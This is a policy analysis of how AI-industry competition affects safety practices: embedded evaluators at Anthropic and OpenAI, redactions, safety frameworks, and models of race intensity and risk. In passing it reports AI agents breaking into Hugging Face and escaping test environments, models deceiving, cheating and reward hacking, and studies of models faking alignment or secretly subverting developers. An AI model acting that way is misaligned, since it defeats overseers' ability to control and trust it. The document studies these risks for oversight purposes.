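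The argument depends on whether Anthropic's good example reduces risk more than its speeding up the field increases it. Suppose that by speeding up the field, Anthropic raises the overall risk by half. Its example would then have to cut the risk by a third to break even, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. Anthropic's supporters and critics disagree about the size of both effects, and neither side can measure them. Amodei says that the company has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

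### How high is the top?

Rivals could match everything Anthropic does and still be unsafe. Mowshowitz calls the company's standard "woefully inadequate", and independent ratings partly support him. Anthropic's framework scored the highest of the twelve that SaferAI rated, at 34%. A framework that combined the best of all twelve would reach only 54% of what SaferAI expects from a high-risk industry. In the AI Safety Index, the weakest area is "existential safety", which includes companies' plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. No company got better than a C- in that area, and most got a D or lower.

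The best reply is that leading companies can raise their standards. Anthropic has since let outside assessors work inside the company, which no framework required in 2023. But leading companies can also lower their standards and rivals can follow, which is what Williams and Freund feared when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A leader's example can persuade rivals to drop a safety practice as well as adopt one, because they take the leader's choice as evidence of what is feasible.

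Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the leader set the standard at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race at the time. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leader has an interest in a standard that it already meets and its rivals do not, which is a good reason for somebody else to write the standard, even if the leader's version is sound.

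### Why Amodei now wants laws and a slower pace

Amodei no longer relies on the race to the top alone. In June 2026 he called for compulsory testing of advanced models for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he also proposed that the whole industry slow down.

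He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and it could advance too fast for companies to understand and control it. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This explains why he changed his mind, but it also means that the race to the top, after three years of safety frameworks, had not prepared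 the industry for the models it was building.

Amodei's November essay lists five things a law should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit to itself. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not believe liability alone is enough to keep AI safe. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

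A law like this would delay every American developer equally, so each would lose ground only to foreign competitors. It would also bind companies that recruits and customers can't influence.

Such a law may be hard to pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, notes that Google and OpenAI have also published blueprints for federal legislation, so the leading companies at least agree that there should be some. According to *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* (Parks, 2026), the question could reach a decisive point in the next Congress, which begins in January with Democrats in control of both houses.

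## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Companies could adopt one of Amodei's proposals without waiting for Congress. On September 12, 2026, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. OpenAI signed its first agreements nine weeks later, on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

### What an embedded evaluator does

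An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei's plan would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. This access lets them check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, look for blind spots and report incidents.

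Amodei compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but an AI company invites its evaluators in and can ask them to leave.

Access to private reports lets outside evaluators check whether a company's public claims reflect its own uncertainty. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. METR later read the private version, in which the company sounded less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

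METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version of the risk report could not have made that case nearly as well.

### What it costs the developer

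Evaluators can work while training continues, so they don't have to delay a release. In the keep-or-drop rule, d is therefore close to zero, and nearly all the costs are in c.

Money is the smallest obstacle to placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, roughly one day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Staff time is harder to spare because the people who can explain a training run to an outsider are also the ones running it.

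The evaluators also learn commercially valuable secrets, which could then be stolen from them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) also reports that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and that only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

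Outside evaluators cause little delay, but the expected loss from leaks still rises with race intensity. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a leak lets a rival gain eight weeks. At the illustrative $13 million a week, the expected loss is about $5 million a year, which a large developer would hardly notice. If the race became ten times as intense, the loss would be $52 million a year. A developer in that position can keep the evaluators but show them less or let them publish less.

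Finally, the findings may be unwelcome. A developer that pays for a private review can withhold a bad result, but journalists, regulators and anyone suing the company can read a published one.

### From a pilot to a pledge

Outside evaluators had already worked with AI companies in this way before September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. One METR researcher had also spent three weeks on a separate exercise on Anthropic's systems. These projects were short, whereas Amodei promised "ongoing" and "employee-like" access.

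Altman called this a "great idea" on social media and said OpenAI would follow. He added that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law before acting on safety.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light one-page pact that formalises self-regulation. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text refers only vaguely to future laws. Anthropic's Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the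 commitments legal force.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators, and says the company is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

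OpenAI signed with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks.

### The two arrangements compared

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the closest match to METR's with Anthropic, since both involve six people. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. It has four claims to check:

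1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The terms below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's account of its work at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo and OpenAI at length.

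| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
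| Publication | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, but claims based on staff interviews need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Disclosing limits | METR can say that Anthropic redacted something and whether its findings depended on it | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions, list questions it couldn't assess, and say if OpenAI refused to confirm something |

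OpenAI's version compares well in the last three rows. Apollo has explicit protection against the redaction of bad news, and a refusal to confirm something would itself be informative. The versions differ in how long the evaluators stay and what they can look at.

METR's work at OpenAI is limited in a similar way. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

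### How much an evaluator can tell the public

METR published its first report from this deeper access on November 5. Most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Readers can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

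Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, though three weeks earlier it had announced a narrower policy that limited redactions to set categories. The assessment may have begun under an older agreement. If it did not, the announced categories cover almost everything that matters.

METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silence, because readers know roughly what is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Careful experts might disagree about which is right, and only those given access by Anthropic can assess the evidence themselves.

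Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had warned about this in September, writing in a personal capacity. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because an auditor needs clear claims to check and accepted methods for checking them. AI companies seldom make such claims, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks standards will not develop if everyone has to rely on judgments whose basis they cannot see.

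The redactions are consistent with the leak calculation. Anthropic gave METR wide access and accepted an unwelcome conclusion about its threshold, but withheld the details that rivals could use. Those details become more valuable as the race intensifies, so the published reports may become less detailed even if evaluators continue to work inside the company.

### What OpenAI left out

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners, but says they don't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. Because OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's commitment, he thinks the company appears to be retreating from it. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to something fuller. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

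The missing access could matter, because an OpenAI team had noticed warning signs weeks before the break-in. According to Basu, the New York Times later reported that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. An evaluator who could move around the building and talk to anyone might have heard about this in conversation, while one assigned to a particular training run would have needed to be on the right run. Under Apollo's terms, an evaluator who did hear about it could not publish it on an employee's word alone.

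A limited pilot has advantages, though. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Six people cannot inspect a whole AI company, and a team with four defined claims to check may produce a clearer answer than one told to look for problems in general. OpenAI also chose four groups with different methods, so it may learn which methods find problems. And the pilot concentrates on training and internal use, where the trouble began in 2026 and which pre-release tests don't cover.

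These are good reasons to start small, but they don't explain why OpenAI announced no date for granting the access Altman promised. A company that sees its pilot as a first step could announce what it plans to do next.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.

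The evaluators also have material ties to the industry. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and credits to run them for its research. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little incentive to alarm them about it. Goodfire's position is unusual because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down.

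METR's finding about the early warning threshold counts against the strongest version of Gyges's criticism, since a captured evaluator would have had strong reason to leave it out. But the finding was fairly mild, because METR agreed that the actual risk was low. METR may also have influenced Anthropic's admission to investors five days later that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, although the company had other reasons to be frank.

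Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish but can't order Anthropic to stop a training run, and it has no right to stay if Anthropic wants it to leave.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google and Meta had already let METR examine their internal models in the spring, so the accord was a smaller change for them than for xAI. A month-long assessment still falls short of a standing team, and it isn't clear that either company has gone further since. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg endorsed several layers of auditing and said the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended.

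xAI's signature is more surprising. Given the Future of Life Institute's doubts that the company has a real safety team, an evaluator with employee-like access might have few colleagues to talk to. Signing also cost xAI very little, because the accord sets no penalty for doing nothing.

No Chinese developer signed. DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of V4 Pro, which is a step towards scrutiny, but such an assessment examines a system and does not have to cover how the company makes decisions.

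The spread of *embedding* is therefore well documented at only two companies, which also compete most directly with each other for researchers, customers and press coverage.

### Why OpenAI followed

Reputation is the best explanation for Altman's pledge. He made it on the same day as Amodei's commitment, when no law required it and the White House Accord was 17 days away. Refusing would have looked bad in a week when both men were calling for a slowdown. Reputation also explains why the pledge was broader than the agreements, since a promise of employee-like access makes news immediately and few people read the terms released nine weeks later.

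The July break-in made such a pledge more valuable. Cotra links the discussion of outside evaluators to that summer's incidents, and OpenAI had the most to repair. The subjects OpenAI chose also fit this explanation, since it had failed in training runs, internal use and monitoring. But METR's pilot with four companies began in February, so the idea came before the break-in. The break-in also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic moved first, although Anthropic's own models had also escaped from test environments.

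The accord came too late to cause the pledges, though both companies may have been trying to act before the government did. Three days after the pledges, a House committee held a briefing on loss-of-control incidents with Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face. The accord probably had more influence on what OpenAI delivered. Under it, companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators but did not promise to give them the access an employee has. OpenAI's agreements match those terms much better than they match what Altman said.

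Competition seems to have produced the promise, the break-in made it urgent, and the accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. But this is only one case, and the three causes acted within a few months of each other, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The other signatories offer a partial test. If the accord is the main cause, Google, Meta and xAI should all bring in outside evaluators on modest terms. If companies are mostly competing for safety-minded recruits, Google will probably offer wider access and xAI will probably do nothing.

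### Signs that the practice has lasted

Apollo's four months of work with OpenAI will end in the spring of 2027. OpenAI could then renew the work, expand it to include the access Altman promised, or end it. A renewal would be the strongest evidence that the practice can survive competition if it came when OpenAI was behind its competitors and the summer's break-in was no longer in the news.

Another measure is the amount of redaction, which readers can track using METR's table of withheld evidence. If the share of important evidence that METR can discuss falls with each report, the arrangement is shrinking even if the headcount stays the same.

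Evaluators should also keep their access after publishing a damaging finding. Neither company has yet faced a report that made it cancel a product launch or lose a large contract. If an evaluator published such a report and still had access to the company six months later, that would be good evidence that the right to publish is real.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish ideas by December 15 on how governments could help with embedded evaluation, such as how to pay for it, secure evaluators' access and keep them independent. Public funding would weaken the objection that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. A legal right of access would do more, because a company could no longer end an inspection by withdrawing permission.

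## What the cases share, and how closely race intensity is tied to risk

Embedded evaluators are the newest of the seven cases and the hardest to judge, because companies have had little time to drop them. The table compares all seven by who benefits, whether buyers can see the measure, how long it takes, and whether a court or regulator punishes companies for not having it. Refusals are listed separately from weapons filters, and tests separately from the reports on them, because the answers differ.

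| Measure | Who benefits | Visible to buyers? | Delay | Penalty for omitting it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Customers and outsiders | Yes | Little | Lawsuits possible | Kept |
| Weapons filters | Outsiders | Mainly when they misfire | Can save time | None | Kept at Anthropic and OpenAI, narrowed at Anthropic |
| Agents that do as asked | Customers | Obvious faults only | Varies | Liability possible | Uneven between developers |
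| Limits on sexualised images and teenagers' chats | Victims and young users | Yes | Little | Fines, bans, lawsuits | Added after public harm |
| Long tests before release | Mostly outsiders | Hardly | Weeks or months | None | Weakened |
| System cards | Mostly outsiders | Yes, but few look | Days | None until recently | Weakened in 2025, partly restored by law |
| Promise to pause | Outsiders | Yes | No upper limit | None | Dropped or weakened, with short pauses since |
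| Safety frameworks | Mostly outsiders | Yes | Almost none | Small fines since 2026 | Spread to twelve companies, now required by some laws |
| Embedded evaluators | Mostly outsiders | Partly | Almost none | None | New, and narrower at OpenAI than promised |

The delay a practice causes is the best predictor in the table of whether it survives. Long tests and open-ended promises to pause take the most time, and companies have scaled back both. Most of the faster practices are still in use at several companies, even when they mainly help people who aren't the developer's customers.

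Practices that survive often do so in an undemanding form, though. Anthropic kept its filters but narrowed some of them after customers complained. Many important commitments in the frameworks depend on phrases such as "as appropriate". Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can see that these measures exist but can't easily see how much they do, so a count of surviving practices will overstate how much safety has survived.

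When a company added or restored a costly measure, a public failure or a government deadline usually came first. xAI restricted Grok's image editing after the scandal, OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped, and half of the twelve frameworks appeared in the month of the Paris summit.

Nine rows from a handful of companies are too few to test this pattern properly. Anyone who already knows how a case ended can also easily answer the four questions to fit that outcome.

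### Cases that do not fit

Weapons filters have lasted even though they protect outsiders and no American law requires them. They save Anthropic time only because its own rules would otherwise hold a model back, and the keep-or-drop rule doesn't explain why the company follows those rules.

System cards take only days to write, but several companies published them late or not at all in 2025. Developers can drop a measure that earns them nothing even when it takes little time. Cheating agents are a different kind of exception, because customers want agents that don't cheat, but xAI still sold one that cheated in about half of its runs.

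Anthropic's November delay fits worst. It is slow, outsiders get most of the benefit, and neither a law nor an incident forced it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. At the illustrative race intensity of $13 million a week, the wait costs $26 million per model, and customers would not notice if Anthropic cut it to three days.

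One explanation is that Anthropic's managers care enough about safety to lose money over it. Another is that the race had become less intense. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A company that expects its closest rival to slow down has less to lose by waiting. If Anthropic kept to its delay while OpenAI sped up, the first explanation would be much more likely.

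### What coupling means

Suppose the general pattern is right, and competition weakens slow measures but leaves most fast ones in place. The added danger from a fiercer race then depends on *coupling*, which is how strongly race intensity affects the chance of a safety failure.

Coupling matters because developers rely on several layers of protection, none of them dependable alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten techniques fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail at the same moments, the chance is still 10%, so nine of the ten add no protection.

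An intense race could make safeguards fail together. Suppose a disaster requires two failures: tests before release miss a model's ability to break into computer networks, and the company's monitoring then misses an agent using that ability. Both failures are more likely when a company is in a hurry. Assume that the two failures are independent at any given race intensity, and that there is an even chance the race will be intense. The figures in the table are invented.

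| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each failure in an intense race | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Chance of each failure in a calm race | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Average chance of each failure | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The two averages multiplied | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Actual chance of both failures | 0.20 | 0.1625 |
| Actual chance of both if an intense race has a 0.9 chance | 0.328 | 0.1945 |

Under tight coupling, the chance of both failures is

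0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.20

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.16, which is a fifth too low. Under loose coupling the averages are the same, but multiplying them gives almost the right answer.

When the chance of an intense race rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk of disaster rises by 64% under tight coupling and by 20% under loose coupling. A loosely coupled developer still has a substantial risk in any race, but slowing the race would help it less than it would help a tightly coupled one.

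The chance of both failures has two parts:

m² + q(1 − q)(h − l)²

Here q is the chance of an intense race, h and l are the chances of each failure in an intense race and a calm one, and m is the average chance of each failure. The second part is the error from multiplying averages. It is largest when q is one half and shrinks as an intense race becomes certain. At q = 0.9 it accounts for only 0.014 of the 0.328, and the rest comes from higher failure rates.

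So a forecaster who is sure that the race will be intense can still multiply the failure rates, provided they come from an intense race. Using rates from calmer years would be a much worse mistake, giving 0.04 instead of 0.36 in the tightly coupled example.

The error from multiplying averages grows with the number of safeguards. If a disaster required five such failures, with an even chance of an intense race, multiplying the averages would give about 1%, but the true figure under tight coupling would be 3.9%.

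Coupling has a different effect when either failure alone can cause a disaster. If the chance of an intense race is 0.5, the chance of at least one failure is 0.60 under tight coupling and 0.64 under loose coupling, because tightly coupled failures overlap more. If the chance of an intense race is 0.9, the chance of at least one failure is 0.79 under tight coupling and 0.69 under loose coupling. Tight coupling therefore makes a developer more sensitive to the race in both kinds of case, but it doesn't always raise the total risk.

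### More than one common cause

Philosophers call this structure a conjunctive fork. A common cause makes two otherwise independent effects more likely, and the correlation between them disappears among cases where the cause is the same. *Do Reichenbachian Common Cause Systems of Arbitrary Finite Size Exist?* (2017) discusses the more general possibility that several common causes together produce a correlation.

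AI safety may well be like this. Two safeguards could fail together because the company was in a hurry, but also because the same engineers built both or because both depend on the same training method. Some of the correlation would then remain even if the race slowed down.

Forecasters can easily miss such connections. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He reached his estimates by dividing the argument into premises and judging how likely each was if the earlier ones were true. He warned that people may underestimate how correlated the premises are, because it is hard to imagine properly what one would believe after learning that the earlier ones were true. But he also warned that using very few premises can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

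### Does the survival of some measures show that coupling is loose?

Refusal training and weapons filters have survived years of hard competition, but this does not prove that competition affects only a small part of safety work, or that race intensity is only loosely tied to risk.

The conclusion doesn't follow for catastrophes if the surviving measures prevent everyday harm and the weakened ones guard against rare disasters. Suppose a developer has ten safety measures, eight against ordinary faults and two against catastrophe. In an intense race it drops the last two, and its customers notice no change. But if those two had been preventing three-quarters of catastrophes, the risk of catastrophe is now four times as high. Race intensity can therefore be more closely tied to the risk of a pandemic than to the risk of a chatbot insulting users, even at the same company.

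The record partly matches this example. Long tests and promises to pause, which were mainly precautions against extreme dangers, have weakened the most, while everyday refusals have weakened almost not at all. Weapons filters are the important exception, because they guard against a rare disaster and are still in use.

Dung and Mai find a similar division among methods of training a model to behave well. They took seven techniques and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one. One condition is that developers are unwilling or unable to pay the alignment tax. The other six are technical:

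- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Several models collude against their overseers.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Would developers pay for it? | Technical conditions that might defeat it (of 6) |
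|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rank a model's answers | Yes | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI judges the answers | Yes | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Yes | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts inside a model | Yes | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs | No | 1 to 3 |
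| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | No | 0 to 2 |

The ranges cover conditions that Dung and Mai leave open or describe differently in different places.

The first three techniques are cheap, fit easily into the way companies already train models, and share almost all of their weaknesses. Even if all three survive competition, a developer that uses them could still have very little protection against a model that fakes good behaviour, so their survival is less reassuring than it looks.

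Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for the last two techniques, because of the risk of falling behind, so they suggest public funding instead. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, rests on argument rather than experiments. They know of no leading model trained by iterated amplification, and Scientist AI is still a proposal. The lists of weaknesses for these two techniques may be short partly because researchers have had less chance to find them.

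### Commercial work that also guards against disaster

Some work that customers pay for, most plausibly reliability research, may also reduce extreme risks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) states the connection in its title. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) treats the break-in at Hugging Face as a prominent example of reward hacking. If developers please customers by training agents not to reward hack, they also make such attacks less likely.

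Anthropic's August research on models that learned to cheat supports the same view. So does representation engineering, which requires few resources and has only two of the six technical weaknesses in Dung and Mai's analysis. They think combining it with debate would cover almost all of the conditions, if the two are compatible.

A fiercer race may reduce the number of new safety techniques, but developers can still use the existing ones. Amodei points out that other companies can adopt a technique once its inventors have published it. Risk should therefore depend less on race intensity when safeguards take a lot of work to invent but little computing to run, such as Anthropic's newer filters, which add only about 1% to the computing a model needs.

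This reply works better for careless cheating than for patient deception. A model that hides its aims until it has more power would look reliable to customers, and human feedback might only teach it to hide them better. Commercial safeguards may also be missing where they matter most. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test that the company ran without protections ChatGPT's customers had.

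Gray Swan's tracker offers a way to check whether commercial and catastrophic safety go together. It measures how often agents cheat and how often a single attack gets past a model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 8.0% |

The model that cheats less also has the stronger chemical safeguards. Two models are weak evidence, but Gray Swan has tested 54 on misuse and 20 on cheating, which is enough for a comparison. A strong correlation between the two sets of results would suggest a common cause. That cause could be race intensity, but it could also be the developer's wealth or the size of its safety team.

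### An experiment with a simplified race

Several writers argue that racing raises risk in many ways at once, which would tie risk closely to race intensity. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would leave less time to solve alignment, divert resources from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. It could also encourage programmers to loosen restraints on their systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add nuclear instability to the list. These arguments give reasons to expect a close link, but they don't measure how close it is.

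The closest thing to a measurement is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who came from 172 pairs. Most of the others failed a comprehension test or ran out of time. Each player ran an imaginary company competing against one other, under these rules:

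1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
2. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
3. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.
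4. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or both got 50 if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A point was worth two pence. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe for nine rounds could expect about 7 points each, while two who always chose Safe would get 59 each. Players in that group still chose Unsafe in 56% of their decisions after the first round. They had some reason to, because a single unsafe round was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe.

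The researchers had planned to test whether players were more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and found that they were not. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data and found three.

Players tended to copy their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of a player doing the same more than doubled, which would turn a 50% chance into about 70%. Players also responded to their position in the race. When both had just chosen Safe, being one step behind would turn a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe into about 57%. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this link was not statistically significant after accounting for copying and position.

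The effect of position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, it was slightly reversed, so those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the effects of copying and position both narrowly missed significance.

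The experiment also can't directly measure how closely race intensity is tied to risk, because race intensity never changed. Every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules, and only the risk of a setback differed. An experiment that offered some pairs 20 points and others 500 would come much closer. Setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm many people who have no part in the race.

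If real companies copy each other, that would still matter for the worked example, which assumed that failures are independent at any given race intensity. If one company's unsafe choice leads another to make one too, their failures will be correlated even when race intensity stays the same. Safe choices could spread in the same way.

### Models in which speed competes with safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, vary the amount of competition, but only in a mathematical model. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe caused by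 a rival would hurt them anyway, so they may as well try to win.

The close link between race intensity and risk is an assumption of the model, not a result. In the model, all safety work draws on one budget, and anything a firm adds to speed comes out of safety. Refusal training doesn't fit this assumption, because customers pay for it. The assumption is more plausible for safety work that no customer wants, which includes much of the work meant to prevent catastrophe.

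A fiercer race can raise the risk even when developers drop no safety measures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company's safety effort stays fixed, and competition affects only how much computing it uses to make models more capable. The danger at any moment depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are improving, and how much the company has learned about safety. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

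Racing companies get through this period in 18 months. A common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months, giving companies more time to learn, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If the companies kept racing but each had to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the chance would fall only to about 54%.

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He describes his figures as illustrative, and they are not evidence that the risk is close to 75%. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. If researchers need time to understand each new generation of models, a faster race gives them less time, even if companies keep every test, filter and evaluator. Gan's main calculation assumes that AI speeds up safety research less than it speeds up everything else. The effect would be weaker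 if AI sped up both equally.

Gan also uses the model to assess the White House Accord. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much from moving faster, and the race does not slow down.

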